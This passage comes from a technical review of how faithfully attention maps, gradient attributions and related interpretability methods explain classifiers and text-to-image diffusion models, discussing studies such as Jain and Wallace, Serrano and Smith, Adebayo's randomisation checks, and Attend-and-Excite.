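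Computing a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end processor. Each graph covers one feature at one location and one denoising step, not the whole image. For image features, the identified earlier features accounted for only 46 per cent of the value on average, while reconstruction and truncation errors accounted for 30 per cent. The graph also can't show why a patch attended to a word, because the attention weights stay fixed.

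In the graphs for 20 image features, the share of influence from the text fell from 89.9 to 5.4 per cent over the four steps of FLUX-schnell. An intervention confirmed this pattern for one concept, "cat". Suppressing its text features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps never did.

Mazur and colleagues examined a case where a prompt for a white stop sign produced a red one. In the graph for a feature representing red regions, they found that features active on the words "stop sign" increased redness, while features for "white" reduced it. The association with stop signs was stronger. A heat map could show attention to all three words without revealing that "white" and "stop sign" had opposite effects.

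They tested this explanation on eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, with 30 seeds each. Every intervention suppressed the red feature, and most also suppressed three companion features. An annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced each one. The table gives percentages of pictures.

| Choice of companion features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
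|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The companion features from the graph corrected the colour most often, but their lead over features that were often active together with red was not statistically significant. They destroyed fewer objects than those features did, but on the prompt for a blue strawberry they destroyed the object with all 30 random seeds.

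Mazur and colleagues multiplied these features by −80, whereas multiplying them by 0 would have removed them. Such a large change pushes the network far outside its normal range. The results therefore show that the features can control colour, but they are weaker evidence that the features caused the original error at their normal strength.

In another experiment, a text feature active on "dog" appeared to suppress cat features. Inverting it alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in one of 36 pictures. Doing both, at lower strengths, did so in 13. Each result agreed with the graph. However, the researchers chose their case studies after inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so the examples show what the method can find but don't establish how often its explanations are right.

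### Asking questions about internal activations

*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes an activation oracle, a language model with 8 billion parameters that answers users' ordinary-language questions about a generation from the internal activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network condenses the activations for all image patches into 64 vectors and inserts them into the language model. Training used 500,000 generations and about 2.5 million questions and answers about the prompts and finished pictures.

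The oracle can answer questions about details that the prompt left open, such as what colour the letter will be for the prompt "capital letter a". The test covered 6,000 questions about 1,000 new generations. At steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, the oracle was more accurate than a larger vision-language model that was given the partly denoised picture. It did poorly without activations or with activations from the wrong picture, so its accuracy did not come from the questions alone.

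Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly accurate at step 6, while answers about texture, clothing and colour improved more in later steps. This need not conflict with the finding that colour becomes fixed early, because that experiment tests whether a new prompt can still change the colour, while this one tests whether the oracle can read it. Yamamoto and colleagues note that a wrong answer may mean either that the information is absent or that the oracle can't extract it. Even when an answer is correct, the generator may not use the information.

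Their component-swapping experiment tests more directly what the model uses. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They then used gradients through the oracle to estimate how much each of 1,375 components contributed to the difference in the oracle's answers. They replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked components with those from the other generation and checked whether the attribute changed.

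Swapping the four components that the oracle ranked highest succeeded in 56.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.5 per cent when the vision-language model guided the ranking and 7.5 per cent for random components. With 32 components, the rates were 86.3, 60.0 and 12.5 per cent. The oracle therefore identified components that affect the picture, at least for the five attributes tested. Another language model judged the results, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. They also trained oracles for only one generator.

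The feed-forward layer in the generator's first block ranked high at all three steps for every attribute whose rankings the paper shows, while many of the other important components varied with the attribute. A cross-attention map leaves out feed-forward layers, so it would miss this component whichever heads and steps the user chose.

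## How reliable attention and gradient explanations proved in classifiers and language models

Many papers on language models present attention weights as explanations, assuming that the words with the highest weights are responsible for the output. In 2019, several researchers tested this assumption on text classifiers. Most of the classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward, and they had one or two attention layers near the output. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks, but people still cite the results for and against attention maps. Researchers also ran similar tests on gradient methods.

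### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether words with high attention weights also score highly on other measures of importance, and whether moving the weights to other words changes the prediction. Both should be true if attention explains the prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions about a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

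For the first test, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Their main model read each text in both directions, so the representation of every word also contained its context. A simpler model processed each word separately. The table gives the mean correlation with attention. For tasks with two categories, it shows the first category only.

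| Task | Gradient, words in context | Gradient, separate words | Leaving words out, words in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

Attention agreed fairly well with the gradient when the model processed words separately, but poorly when it mixed them. This is probably because attention selects positions, and after mixing, a position no longer stands for one word. Abnar and Zuidema's later experiment on transformers supports this explanation, since raw attention matched the effect of removing words much better in the first layer than in the last.

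A low correlation between two measures does not show which one is wrong. Gradient scores and scores from leaving words out correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by about 0.2 to 0.25. This is some evidence against attention, but it is not conclusive.

### Different weights, same prediction

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the text and the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for adversarial weights $\tilde\alpha$, which differ as much as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ but keep the output within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$:

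$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of weights are. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities.

Jain and Wallace report that one can very often find adversarial attention weights, which differ from the model's own but give almost the same output, and that shuffling the weights often has little effect. In their main example, the model gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01 (very negative) and put most of its attention on "waste". Adversarial weights that favoured "was" also gave 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

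The arithmetic of these models shows how this can happen. The output is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_th_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\alpha_ts_t\Big),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the representation at position $t$, $\theta$ contains the weights of the output layer, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose the network has spread the review's negative tone over the whole sentence, so that "waste" and "was" both have $s_t=-4.6$. Any division of the attention between them then gives $\sigma(-4.6)=0.01$.

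Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the adversarial weights did not come from a model. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and adjusted them freely, one text at a time. A real model uses the same parameters for every text, so parameters that give "was" more weight than "waste" in this review might also change the model's attention in thousands of others.

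They proposed four tests that keep the model intact:

- **Equal weights.** Give every word the same weight. If the classifier works just as well, the task does not need attention and cannot show whether attention explains anything.
- **Random seeds.** Train the model several times from different starting points, to learn how much attention ordinarily varies.
- **Frozen weights.** Give the trained attention weights to a simple network that processes words separately. If they help it, they contain information about which words matter.
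- **Adversarial training.** Train a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. If the predictions soon drift apart, the attention is hard to manipulate.

Adversarial training sometimes found reliable alternatives to the original attention, but these did poorly in the test with frozen weights. The original attention therefore contained information about the words that was missing from the alternatives. Attention's performance depended heavily on the task.

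Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes their argument as saying that attention provides an explanation, though not the only one. This is a good answer to the claim that alternative weights disqualify the original ones, because the model still used the original weights even if others would have produced the same output. But it does not solve the problem of mixed representations. Even if the model attended to the position of "was", the negative tone there may have come from "waste".

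### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier test for attention. They ignored everything before the attention layer and tested only whether the weights show which of that layer's inputs affect the decision. They trained classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten categories each. To remove an input, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one, so that the combined representation would not shrink to a size that did not occur in training.

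Serrano and Smith first compared removing the input with the highest weight and removing a random one. Removing the highest-weighted input usually changed the output probabilities more, as expected, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. They found this surprising, because these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify, say, a question about sports.

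"Is Attention Interpretable?" then removed inputs in ranked order until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Checking every possible subset was not feasible, so the paper compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the winning category's probability with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often beat the random order. But in ten of the 16 models that mixed context into their inputs, the gradient needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking, but only slightly.

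This last result is the most useful for choosing a method. It supports the gradient-weighted attention that Chefer and colleagues later developed, and it suggests that most of the information about importance comes from the gradient. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder conclusion than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper suggests.

### How the dispute developed

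Researchers responded to the criticism by changing attention or how they interpreted it. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparser attention, guided training, and measures that use the length of the transformed vectors as well as the weights. It also mentions a more basic challenge from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should try to make attention faithful when other importance measures already exist. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises the replies to Jain and Wallace as showing that attention can give robust explanations in some cases.

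Some recent work still uses attention to explain predictions but tests those explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, uses attention to pick out important sentences. It then removes the sentences with the highest attention to see how the predictions change.

Other researchers switched off whole attention heads instead of reading the weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this work, which found that heads specialise, for example in continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, but that many are redundant. In a translation model studied by Voita and colleagues, removing heads until only 21 per cent of the attention parameters remained lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by no more than 0.15 points. Some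 heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

Redundancy complicates the results on both sides. Two heads that supply the same information both look unimportant when only one is removed at a time, as do the words "turboprop" and "airplane" in a prompt. Kadem and Zheng also describe backup heads, which become active only when another head is missing. A small effect after one removal is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the removed part. This also applies to the 84 to 90 per cent of cases in which Serrano and Smith saw no change in the model's decision.

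Switching off a head can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Instead of setting the head's output to zero, researchers can replace it with its average over many inputs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Kadem and Zheng note that researchers have hardly applied these methods to cross-attention, which most text-to-image maps depend on.

The review is a useful guide to the methods, but its account of the older papers needs checking. It reports that Serrano and Smith found a correlation of 0.28 between gradient scores and the effect of removing heads from BERT, but they tested a different kind of classifier and did not remove heads.

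### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised a simple check for gradient methods and their relatives. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from layer to layer, and drew the map again. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a companion test, they trained the network on shuffled labels and checked that the map changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* collects the published results:

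| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Passes |
| Gradient × input | Passes | Passes |
| SmoothGrad | Passes | Passes |
| Integrated gradients | Passes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM and variants | Mixed | – |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Fails |
| Deconvolution | Fails | – |

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution both discard negative values as they work backward through the network. Their maps look crisp because they pick up edges in the picture, but maps from an untrained network show much the same edges. These failures remain the best-known result of the test, and neither method is a sensible choice for explaining a trained model.

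Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a meaningless map computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would also change when the weights changed, and so would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the check as necessary but not sufficient. It also limits each result to the implementation, architecture and dataset tested, rather than applying it to the method's formula in general.

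Comparing the maps from a trained and a random network can also mislead. Gradient × input gives zero to every black pixel, whatever the weights, so in a picture that is 90 per cent black, the two maps agree exactly on 90 per cent of the pixels, even if they have nothing in common elsewhere. The choice of which layer to randomise matters for attention rollout, which uses only the attention matrices. Randomising the final layer, which computes the category scores, destroys the classifier but leaves the rollout map unchanged.

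### Limits of additive attributions

Jain and Wallace found that very different attention can produce the same prediction. Gradients have a similar weakness, since researchers have constructed nearly identical pictures with the same prediction but very different gradient maps. This can happen even with a function of two pixels, $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At (1.001, 1.000) the gradient assigns all the credit to the first pixel, and at (1.000, 1.001) it assigns all of it to the second, while the output stays at 1.001. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would switch in the same way. SmoothGrad reduces the problem.

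Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods compute different quantities. Even within integrated gradients, changing the baseline from zero to an average input can reverse the sign of most scores. Disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share a target, a baseline and a definition of an absent feature.

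Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of the conflict is unavoidable. As the survey summarises their theorems, no attribution method can have all of the following properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, as with integrated gradients.
- **Linearity.** If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **Faithfulness to behaviour.** The scores correctly indicate how the model would respond to changes in the features.

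A model with one feature shows why an explanation can be complete without being faithful. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=4x-3x^2$ both go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both cases. But at the input, $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of −2. A small increase in the feature would raise $f$ and lower $g$, and a user could not predict the direction from the score.

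The example also shows that the conflict disappears if the model can only fit straight lines, so it concerns models that can fit curves, as neural networks can. The theorem applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values because they are complete and linear. It does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete. They correctly give the slope at the input but miss the effects of larger changes. Attention weights also lack completeness, but being outside the theorem does not make them faithful. Making a particular change and running the model again is a more reliable way to learn that change's effect.

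### Blanked-out inputs and retraining

Deletion tests remove parts of an input, which can produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on. A classifier trained on photographs can't be relied on to score an image sensibly when half the pixels are black. If its score for "dog" drops sharply, the missing pixels may have been important, or the image may have become too unlike the training photographs.

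Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate these explanations. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new classifier on the altered pictures, and measures its accuracy. Pictures with holes now match the classifier's training data. A good attribution should lower accuracy much more than removing the same number of random pixels. In the reverse test, KAR (keep and retrain), the experimenter keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, and the new classifier should still be able to learn from them.

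*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests, but every point on its curve requires training a network, so researchers have used it only at small scale. ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, which may use different features from the original. If the original relied entirely on a dog's ears, the retrained one may learn to use the tail. Accuracy then stays high after the ears are removed, even though the map was right to highlight them. The retrained classifier can also use the shape of the removed area, for example by recognizing a dog from a dog-shaped hole.

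### Realistic replacements

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, kept the original classifier and made the damaged pictures realistic instead. They first showed that deleting or blurring random pixels often changed a classifier's answer, sometimes to a category unrelated to the picture, even though most of the content was still visible.

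Their remedy uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the important region. Suppose a classifier's top prediction for a picture is "dog" and its second is "fox". Stable Diffusion repaints the 10 per cent of the picture that a map ranks highest, using the prompt "fox". The map succeeds only if the top prediction becomes "fox", so a switch to an unrelated category does not count. The method repeats this with larger areas, up to 50 per cent. Beyond that, Stable Diffusion often just adds a second object.

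Each success gets a weight

$$w=\frac{|T'\cap(T\cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

where $M$ is the repainted area, and $T$ and $T'$ are the areas that the same attribution method ranks highest for the new category before and after repainting. A high $w$ means that the new answer rests on the repainted area or on parts that already favoured it.

To compare this test with the older ones, Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1, then measured how far a random map's score lay from the average score of real methods. A larger distance means that the test separates real maps from random ones more clearly.

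| Replacement for removed pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

These are convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, repainting scored 0.57, about the same as blur and average colour (0.54), while deletion scored only 0.19. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in the older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, ranked first with repainting. SmoothGrad's maps are scattered, and removing scattered pixels may disrupt a classifier more than removing a compact patch.

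The weight $w$ may account for part of the advantage, because it is calculated from the maps under test and is higher when they stay the same. A useless method that highlighted the centre of every picture would get $w=1$ whenever the answer changed to the second choice. Random maps, drawn afresh each time, would get at most about 0.19 with 10 per cent of the picture repainted. Without the weight, the real methods scored closer together.

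Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between maps when repainting and an older test scored different ones higher. The participants overwhelmingly chose the map that scored higher under repainting. The paper presents this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but people's preferences can establish only plausibility.

The method works only if Stable Diffusion can draw the classifier's second-ranked category recognisably, which held for 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with ResNet-50 and VGG. It also takes longer than blanking out pixels and tests only the explanation of the top-ranked category. Repainting therefore partly answers the original objection. It avoids the strangest pictures, but the result now depends on what a second model paints.

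### The 2026 audit by architecture

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* shows how much a ranking can depend on the details of the test. It tests four classifiers: ViT-Tiny, an ordinary vision transformer; Swin-Tiny, a transformer that merges patches between stages; DenseNet121, a convolutional network; and ResNet18 with added attention modules. It uses rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the rest. The hypothesis is that an explanation is more faithful when it is computed from quantities the model uses to reach a decision, as rollout is from attention.

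The main dataset, WM-811K, contains maps of silicon wafers with nine defect patterns. A second, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products, some with flaws. The audit also ran RISE on every model, with 4,000 random masks per picture. The table gives deletion scores, for which lower is better. The wafer figures come from 198 maps per model, and the product figures from 200 photographs.

| Model and its own method | Wafers, filled with zeros | Wafers, blurred | Wafers, RISE with zeros | Products, own method | Products, RISE |
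|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

On wafers with zeros as the filler, rollout on ViT-Tiny did far better than Grad-CAM on the other models, with a mean score of 0.211 over three training runs against 0.432 to 0.525 (lower is better). With blur as the filler, it lost this advantage and ResNet18 came first. On the product photographs, ViT-Tiny with rollout came last.

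The hypothesis therefore holds for one dataset and one filler. Zeros are a reasonable filler for wafers because they also mark the empty background, whereas blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the classifier to recognise. These results compare combinations of model and method, so they do not show that rollout beats Grad-CAM on the same network.

RISE beat every model's own method on the wafers, though the test somewhat favored it because both RISE and the test set parts of the input to zero. On the products, RISE lost to Grad-CAM on all three models in the deletion test. The insertion test reversed the winner for three of the four models, so reporting only one of these tests could favor either method. For ResNet18, Grad-CAM was better on deletion (0.413 against 0.886) and RISE was better on insertion (0.905 against 0.846).

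Two further results bear on how people judge maps by eye. On the wafers, Grad-CAM for ResNet18 produced nearly the same blob in the upper left corner whatever the defect. Such a map scores well for stability because small changes to the input barely change it, but it reveals almost nothing about the input. On the products, ViT-Tiny's rollout maps overlapped the real flaws best, with an IoU of 0.244, but had the worst score of the models' own methods on the deletion test, which measures faithfulness.

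### Reporting an attribution

Since so many choices affect the result, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of what a study should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the exact number explained |
| 2 | The units that receive scores, such as pixels or words, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the display |
| 3 | The baseline |
| 4 | What it means for a unit to be absent |
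| 5 | The path or the sampling scheme |
| 6 | Which formal properties, such as completeness, the method has |
| 7 | Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds |
| 8 | The result of at least one randomisation test |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply to the case |

The report can be short. The survey's example for integrated gradients explains the score for the predicted category, using a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline and a path of 200 steps. The result is within 1 per cent of a calculation with 2,000 steps.

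The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and item 9 is too weak. The same survey cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another, and it advises using several measures. The audit gives a concrete reason to report both deletion and insertion, each with at least two fillers.

The list is also meant for methods whose scores divide up a single number. A raw attention map doesn't do this, so items 3 to 6 have no clear answer for it. The other items still apply, especially the second, because DAAM's threshold depends on each map's peak.

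## Testing cross-attention maps on generated images

Most published tests of cross-attention maps compare a word's map with a mask outlining the object that the word names, as Tang and colleagues did when they validated DAAM for nouns. Xiao and Legrady caution that attention maps are not ground-truth object masks. Object masks are also not a ground truth for attribution, because they do not show which word caused the object to appear.

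### Passing an outline test

At every denoising step, the image queries come from a partly formed picture. Once a dog-like shape exists, the queries at its locations match the key for "dog", so the map outlines the shape whether or not the word still affects the image. The word may have acted earlier or through another token, and the map would get the same score.

A cross-attention map can score well for reasons unrelated to its word. *Generate to Ground* (2025), which uses diffusion models to locate the findings in a chest X-ray that a phrase describes, reports that the start token's map already works remarkably well, although that token names no disease. The paper attributes this to the model's bias from the image alone. The end token's map did better still. A good score for the word "pneumonia" is therefore weak evidence about that word unless it is clearly better than the start token's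 score.

### Fine-tuned models

A map can also fail an outline test even when the generator follows the prompt. In *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 163,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. In one version they trained both the text encoder and the denoising network, and in the other they froze the text encoder.

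They then drew maps for the names of eight diseases on real X-rays and compared them with boxes that radiologists had approved. The table gives the maps' AUC, which is the chance, in per cent, that a random point inside the box is brighter on the map than a random point outside it. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column gives a separate classifier's AUC for telling generated pictures of a disease from generated healthy ones.

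| Version | FID of the pictures (lower is better) | AUC of the map | Brightest point inside the box | AUC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 237.6 | 60.6 | 5.7% | – |
| Text encoder trained | 61.9 | 54 | 10% | 77.3 |
| Text encoder frozen | 75.5 | 79 | 45% | 77.1 |

The model with a trained text encoder generated the most realistic images, but its maps had the lowest AUC. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that this model has no semantic understanding of its prompts and learned to rely on confounders, features that merely tend to accompany a disease.

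Two of their own results suggest another explanation. The classifier recognised the diseases about equally well in pictures from both fine-tuned versions, so the prompt evidently still influenced the picture. It may have done so through another token. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the map of the disease's name was darker inside the box than outside, with a contrast-to-noise ratio of −0.23. The ratio for the end-of-prompt token was 0.80. Training may therefore have moved the disease's meaning to the end token. (The classifier may also have responded to artefacts, as Dombrowski and colleagues warn about such checks in general.)

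The trade-off was much weaker on everyday photographs. After 150,000 training steps on COCO, the version with a frozen encoder had a better FID (19.4 against 25.0) and slightly better maps (91.5 against 90.1). The original model's maps scored 91.8. *Generate to Ground* confirms the trade-off for chest X-rays, but *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) shows examples in which fine-tuning made the maps more precise. Test results from the original generator therefore don't establish how accurate a fine-tuned copy's maps are.

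Lakhani and colleagues cite a study by Dombrowski and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning can reduce attribution fidelity. That study compared the maps with boxes on existing X-rays, not on images generated from prompts, so strictly it measured plausibility rather than fidelity.

### Comparing attention before and after removing a word

Testing a map's faithfulness requires changing something and observing the effect on the picture. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) record Stable Diffusion's cross-attention and turn it into a map for each token. They then remove one word from the prompt and regenerate the picture with the same seed. Their stated aim is to establish causal faithfulness.

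Their main measure is a "spike score" for each attention head, which compares how the head's contributions are divided among the tokens before and after the removal. A larger divergence gives a higher score. The score measures a change in attention and doesn't use the generated images, although the experiment produces both images needed for a comparison.

A change in attention is partly automatic, because the softmax has to redistribute the removed word's weight. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the start token, 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "beach". If the other tokens' scores stay the same, removing "dog" raises their weights to 0.857 and 0.143. The total variation distance between the two sets of weights is

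$$\frac12\Big(a_k+\sum_{j\ne k}\Big(\frac{a_j}{1-a_k}-a_j\Big)\Big)=a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the removed word's original weight. The distance here is 0.3, exactly the weight that "dog" had at the start. Maliha and Hougen may use a different divergence, and removing a word from a real prompt also alters the vectors of later words. But any score of this kind will tend to be high for heads that attended strongly to the word, even if those heads had no effect on the picture.

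The score could still help find heads to test. An experimenter could switch off the highest-scoring heads, then an equal number of random heads, and measure how much the picture changes each time. If switching off the high-scoring heads changed the picture more, and changed it where their maps were bright, that would be evidence that the maps are faithful.

### Predicting failures from early attention

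Two systems from 2026 use attention from early in the generation process to predict whether a picture will turn out well. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a generation early if it was going to leave out a requested object. They generated about 45,000 pictures from 4,100 prompts, with 11 seeds per prompt, and used an object detector to label which objects were present.

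Their network, HEaD+, takes three inputs for each object: its name, its cross-attention map and a forecast of the finished picture. To make the forecast, the sampler estimates the final latent directly from the current one. The table shows how often HEaD+ was right at step 25 of 50 with different inputs.

| Inputs | Missing objects detected | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Name and map | 62.4% | 93.8% |
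| Name and forecast | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Map and forecast | 33.7% | 95.2% |
| All three | 77.0% | 93.4% |

Adding the map to the name and forecast improved both figures by about two percentage points. Betti and colleagues say the map had the least impact of the three inputs. The name could account for some of the accuracy in the first row, since generators omit certain objects more often than others, so that row is not clear evidence that the map is informative on its own. The comparison does not include a version with only the name, which would have settled this.

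Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, trained a small convolutional network to predict a score for the whole finished picture from the prompt's attention maps at an early step. The target scores came from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. On FLUX with 25 steps, the network's AUC for separating better from worse pictures was 0.62 at step 1, 0.88 at step 5 and 0.91 at step 10. In their examples, objects that the generator failed to draw had diffuse, fragmented maps. For one prompt, the map for "building blocks" was scattered at step 5, and the finished playroom contained no blocks.

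The high scores may partly reflect differences between prompts. A complicated prompt tends to produce a worse picture with any seed, and a probe could learn to recognise such prompts from their attention. Explaining one picture depends more on differences between seeds for the same prompt, where the probe helped FLUX much less. Using the probe to choose the most promising of ten seeds raised FLUX's average ImageReward score only from 1.02 to 1.06, while SDXL's rose from 0.71 to 0.82.

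The reported gain on FLUX is small compared with a rough estimate of what the probe could achieve. The best of ten values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Across the test set, the probe's predictions at step 5 correlated at about 0.75 with the true ImageReward scores. If the correlation were as high within each prompt, and scores for a single prompt had a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, choosing among ten seeds would raise the score by about 0.23, nearly six times the reported gain. The 0.2 is an assumption, so reporting the correlation within prompts directly would give better evidence.

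Cui and colleagues also found that self-attention predicted quality, with a rank correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.76 for cross-attention. Part of the signal therefore doesn't depend on links between words and image regions. They chose test pictures that covered a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

Both studies show that attention maps carry information about the finished picture, but not that attention causes a generation to succeed or fail, because the noisy latent affects both the attention and the outcome. If an early latent contains nothing that could become a set of blocks, the attention to "building blocks" may be diffuse and the blocks may also fail to appear. The attention would then predict the failure even if it had no effect on the outcome.

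Swapping attention weights between seeds would test whether the weights help cause the blocks to appear. The experimenter would run a seed that fails to produce the blocks, using the attention weights for "building blocks" from a seed that does produce them. If the blocks appeared more often than with weights from a randomly chosen third seed, the weights would be at least part of the cause.

### Editing attention

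Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) came closer to such an experiment in *Attend-and-Excite*. They tried to stop Stable Diffusion from leaving out a subject of the prompt, such as the frog in a prompt for a cat and a frog. They reasoned that each subject's token needs high attention on at least one image patch.

At each step in the first half of generation, the method averages the 16 by 16 attention maps over heads and layers. It discards the start token, an attention sink, and applies a new softmax to the other tokens. After smoothing the map $A_t^s$ for each subject $s$, it finds the subject with the lowest peak and changes the latent to raise that peak:

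$$\mathcal L=\max_s\Big(1-\max_{i,j}A_t^s[i,j]\Big),\qquad z_t'=z_t-\lambda_t\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal L$$

Here $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the change. At three points in the process, the method repeats the update until every subject's peak reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 at the first point, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third.

Chefer and colleagues used smoothing because they found a problem that also matters for explanations: one patch could have high attention even when the generator did not draw the full subject. It might draw only a silhouette that resembled part of an animal's body. With smoothing, a high peak requires attention from neighbouring patches as well.

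Betti and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier benchmark that used 1,000 prompts, each listing five everyday objects. A detector counted the objects in each picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures with at least the stated number of objects. It also includes their own result for HEaD+, which restarts unpromising generations with a new seed.

| Objects present | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | With Attend-and-Excite | With HEaD+ |
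|---|---|---|---|
| At least two | 90.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| At least three | 50.7 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| At least four | 11.7 | 28.0 | 19.5 |
| All five | 0.9 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

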